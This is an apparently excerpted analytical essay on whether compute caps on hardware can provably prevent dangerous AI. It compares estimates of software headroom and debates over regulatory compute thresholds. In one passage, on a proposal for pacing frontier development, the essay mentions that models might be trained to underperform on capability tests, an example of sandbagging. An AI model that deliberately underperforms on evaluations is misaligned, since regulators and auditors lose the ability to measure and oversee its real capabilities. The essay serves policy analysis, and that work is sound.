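The conclusion is very likely true, but the calculations don't prove it. Both totals exceed the memory by less than a fifth, and both assume a particular way of storing the data. The essay itself says the vocabulary wouldn't fit "without compression". If a program could store each word in three bytes, 20,000 words would take 60,000 bytes and fit. A cube of 9 × 9 × 9 molecules would take 52,488 bytes and also fit. Neither program would have much room left for anything else, but a proof would have to show that no other arrangement works.

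The third route, through other computers, needs neither language nor physics. The author notes that computer viruses have been taking over other machines for decades. The essay therefore calls only an individual Commodore 64 almost certainly safe and suggests precautions such as a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. A disk drive under the computer's control would act as additional, slower memory. A proof based on memory has to count every place where the machine can store information, including other machines and perhaps the people who use it.

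The essay points out that finite memory makes some proofs possible that are impossible for an idealised computer with unlimited memory. If a finite machine runs without input, each state of its memory and processor leads to exactly one next state, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. In principle, an examiner with unlimited time could settle the matter by following every starting state until the machine stopped or repeated itself. But a 64 KiB memory holds 524,288 bits and so has 2^524,288 possible contents, a number with more than 157,000 digits, so nobody could ever complete the check. User input would add still more cases, and the examiner would also need a way to recognise dangerous behaviour.

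The essay sorts larger machines by judgement.

| Machine | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Verdict in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10^4 | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975 | 8 MiB | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably safe from creating AGI by accident |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a small modern computer | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous |
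| Watson, an IBM system from 2011 | 16 TiB | 8 × 10^13 | Probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest supercomputers in 2023 | 1,000 TiB | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly dangerous |

The fastest machine in the table is 2.4 × 10^12 times as fast as the Commodore 64. The author admits that this safety margin may seem excessive but doesn't know how to reduce it. The case for the Cray-1 is partly that programmers have had that much power for decades without creating AGI. But such failures can't establish a limit, as desktop chess programs showed in 1997. The author also suggests finding the least hardware that can play chess or Go at expert level, but those experiments have the same weakness.

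Estimates of human memory don't supply the missing number K either. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, roughly what a person would accumulate by storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after considering people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If he is right, 100 gigabytes is enough for a human level of knowledge, but a proof needs an amount that is certainly too little. Byrnes suspects that the 286's maximum of 16 megabytes is too little, but he calls this a hunch. His upper estimate is about 1.5 million times the Commodore's memory, and almost every computer now in use has an amount of memory within that range or above it.

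### How much headroom could remain

The last premise applies to all programs on all hardware, and it depends entirely on the value of H. A widely used starting point is the human brain, which shows that a physical system can reach human-level ability with the brain's resources. Converting its neural activity into FLOP gives an upper limit on C*(L) for that level, but doesn't rule out a better design that needs far less compute.

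Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could be worth about 12 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra compute, or possibly more. The calculation starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that a future model called GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If one operation in each is equally useful, the brain learns with 5 OOM less compute. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 OOM for ways to improve on the brain, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of biological constraints:

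5 + (4 to 10) = 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12

Suppose H is 10^12 and the best current method needs 10^15 FLOP/s to reach some dangerous level. The conditional proof then gives a safe cap of

10^15 / 10^12 = 1,000 FLOP/s

A Commodore 64 is 25 times as fast as a 1,000 FLOP/s cap would allow. At that cap, the 10-billion-weight model from the parity example would take about 230 days to produce a single token. The ends of Forethought's range would put the cap at 1 million FLOP/s or 1 FLOP/s. Even a cap of 1,000 FLOP/s wouldn't be proven safe, because the proof needs an upper bound on headroom, and 12 OOM is the midpoint of a rough estimate.

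Forethought derived the 12 OOM from the compute used in learning, so they are also not an estimate for inference alone. The comparison with the brain gives very different results for learning and for inference. Byrnes estimates that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate of several hundred million for the equivalent ratio in AI. The brain could therefore have a huge advantage over AI models in learning and little or none in inference.

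Byrnes also makes a rough comparison that supports this. He supposes that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, which comes to about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Running GPT-3 on a token and then making one training adjustment takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If this step is comparable to a thought, GPT-3 uses about a tenth of the brain's compute. That is a large assumption, since a thought may achieve much more than a token.

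Byrnes's main estimate is of how much compute inference would take for an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after people widely know how to build one. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed.

He starts from the 10^13 to 10^14 signals that pass through the brain's synapses each second. He allows about one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13. He considers 10^14 very conservative, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods wouldn't have to simulate its neurons. He compares this to software copies of the Super Nintendo games console. A perfect copy needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but versions good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

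If Byrnes is right, Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 1.2 million times the speed of a card that could run a system as capable as von Neumann. The limit would not prevent human-level systems, which is consistent with Aguirre's aim of preventing runaway superintelligence. Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force. Known methods would then still need a lot of compute, but C*(L) would stay low because the better program would still exist.

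Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and AI hardware, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that high intelligence needs high compute. He measures an agent's power by how much knowing its choice of action improves predictions of the future. An agent needs to predict the results of its actions well to have much of this power, and learning to predict a complicated world takes a lot of compute. He adds that evolution selected for efficient designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly produced similar ones, which AI researchers have since rediscovered as neural networks. He therefore thinks a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely.

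Cannell supports this with the history of video games, in which programmers needed only a few years to find out what each new generation of hardware could do. He says no engineer is likely to get Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for realistic graphics, to run on an Atari 2600 from the 1970s. This is convincing for graphics, because the program has to produce a specific and very detailed picture, but an intelligent system can often reach its goal by a simpler route. Cannell himself says that Go is so simple that a very small network is enough to play it, and that most of a brain's power is wasted on it. Some dangerous tasks may also need only a small part of what a brain does.

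Cannell's argument makes large headroom less plausible, but it doesn't give a value for H, because he claims that good prediction takes a lot of compute without saying how much. His argument is also mainly about sudden gains, within days or months, while a proof has to exclude slow ones too. He acknowledges that a proof would be very difficult, and says he can't reveal all of his evidence because it would come too close to a design for AGI.

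Byrnes and Cannell disagree less about the brain than their conclusions suggest. Neither expects a vastly more efficient basic method of thinking. Cannell also puts the brain's activity at about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, but he thinks a graphics chip might need 10^16 FLOP/s to match it. If the best possible program needed at least a tenth of the brain's compute, a safe cap for human-level ability would be below 10^13 FLOP/s on Byrnes's figure, about an eighth of a gaming card's compute, and below 10^15 on Cannell's, the compute of one high-end data-centre chip. So even a proof that the brain is close to optimal would support only very strict caps for human-level ability.

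### Caps as proxies that regulators revise

The usual defence of compute limits doesn't rely on a proof. Heim and Koessler studied the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and in a US executive order revoked in January 2025 (10^26 FLOP). They argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve attention. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a data centre can check it without seeing the model. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so multiplying by the number of chips and weeks gives a rough total. A developer using a given algorithm also can't reduce training compute without losing capability.

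They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these links is imperfect. They therefore want thresholds to be a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification, testing and perhaps temporary precautions, and the test results should then decide which lasting safeguards the model needs. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

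Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether there is a point at which more compute changes a model's risks. Hooker concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. No deployed model met the US threshold at the time, so Hooker saw the rule as based more on a belief about future models than on an audit of existing harm. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They argue that a filter can be useful even if it sometimes selects the wrong models, because later tests can correct the mistake.

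The reply works for a filter that selects too many models, but less well for one that misses a dangerous model, because that model may never reach the tests. It also doesn't apply to a hard cap, which forbids harmless uses if it is too low and permits dangerous ones if it is too high. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a compute-based registration rule has little downside beyond some unnecessary paperwork, while rules that restrict how companies use models need careful cost-benefit analysis. But it adds that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

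Inference compute is a harder basis for a rule than training compute because a model has one training total but can use very different amounts of compute on different questions. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warns that extra inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model, so an inspector could check it only by monitoring use.

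Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about tenfold to allow for later improvements to a finished model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements are equivalent to about tripling training compute each year. At that rate, a tenfold buffer lasts only about two years, so the regulator would also have to revise the threshold.

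Regular revision greatly reduces what the regulator has to assume. If the compute needed by the best known method falls by a factor of r each year, and it takes τ years to notice a change and enforce a lower cap, the safety margin M has to satisfy

M ≥ r^τ

With r = 10 and τ = 1, a tenfold margin is enough, whereas Forethought's estimate would require a trillionfold margin. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. But a secret discovery worth a factor of 100 would immediately exceed a tenfold margin.

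There are also reasons to raise compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler list the burden on officials who have to check the models above a threshold, and evidence that those models are harmless. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm those officials. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that always stays a fixed distance below the largest model. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would rise even while better algorithms made smaller models more dangerous.

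Capability tests can help to decide which way to adjust a limit on compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as a better proxy for risk than training compute, and as easier to evaluate than risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. The government would adjust those shares according to measured capabilities. Companies might train their models to underperform on the tests, but according to the proposal, auditors with access to the company should be able to detect this.

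Without such adjustments, a rule about compute lets something else vary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that a government that fixes how companies divide their compute also fixes the dates at which capabilities arrive. The level of risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If the government fixes a ceiling on risk instead, the dates vary. A government that caps inference similarly has to choose whether to hold compute or capability constant.

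Lowering a compute limit works only while regulators can still enforce it. *The Closing Window* warns that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could still lower the legal threshold, but they would have to monitor an enormous number of ordinary computers to enforce it. An inference cap could require such monitoring sooner, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Byrnes noted in 2023 that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090 cards, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

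Enforcement also becomes much harder once dangerous weights exist. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. If someone releases or steals the weights of a dangerous model that can run on an unmonitored cluster, a lower cap won't stop people from using it. *The Closing Window* adds that governments may recognise such a point only after passing it, since nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many. It therefore recommends that they start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, before they know whether they will need strict limits.
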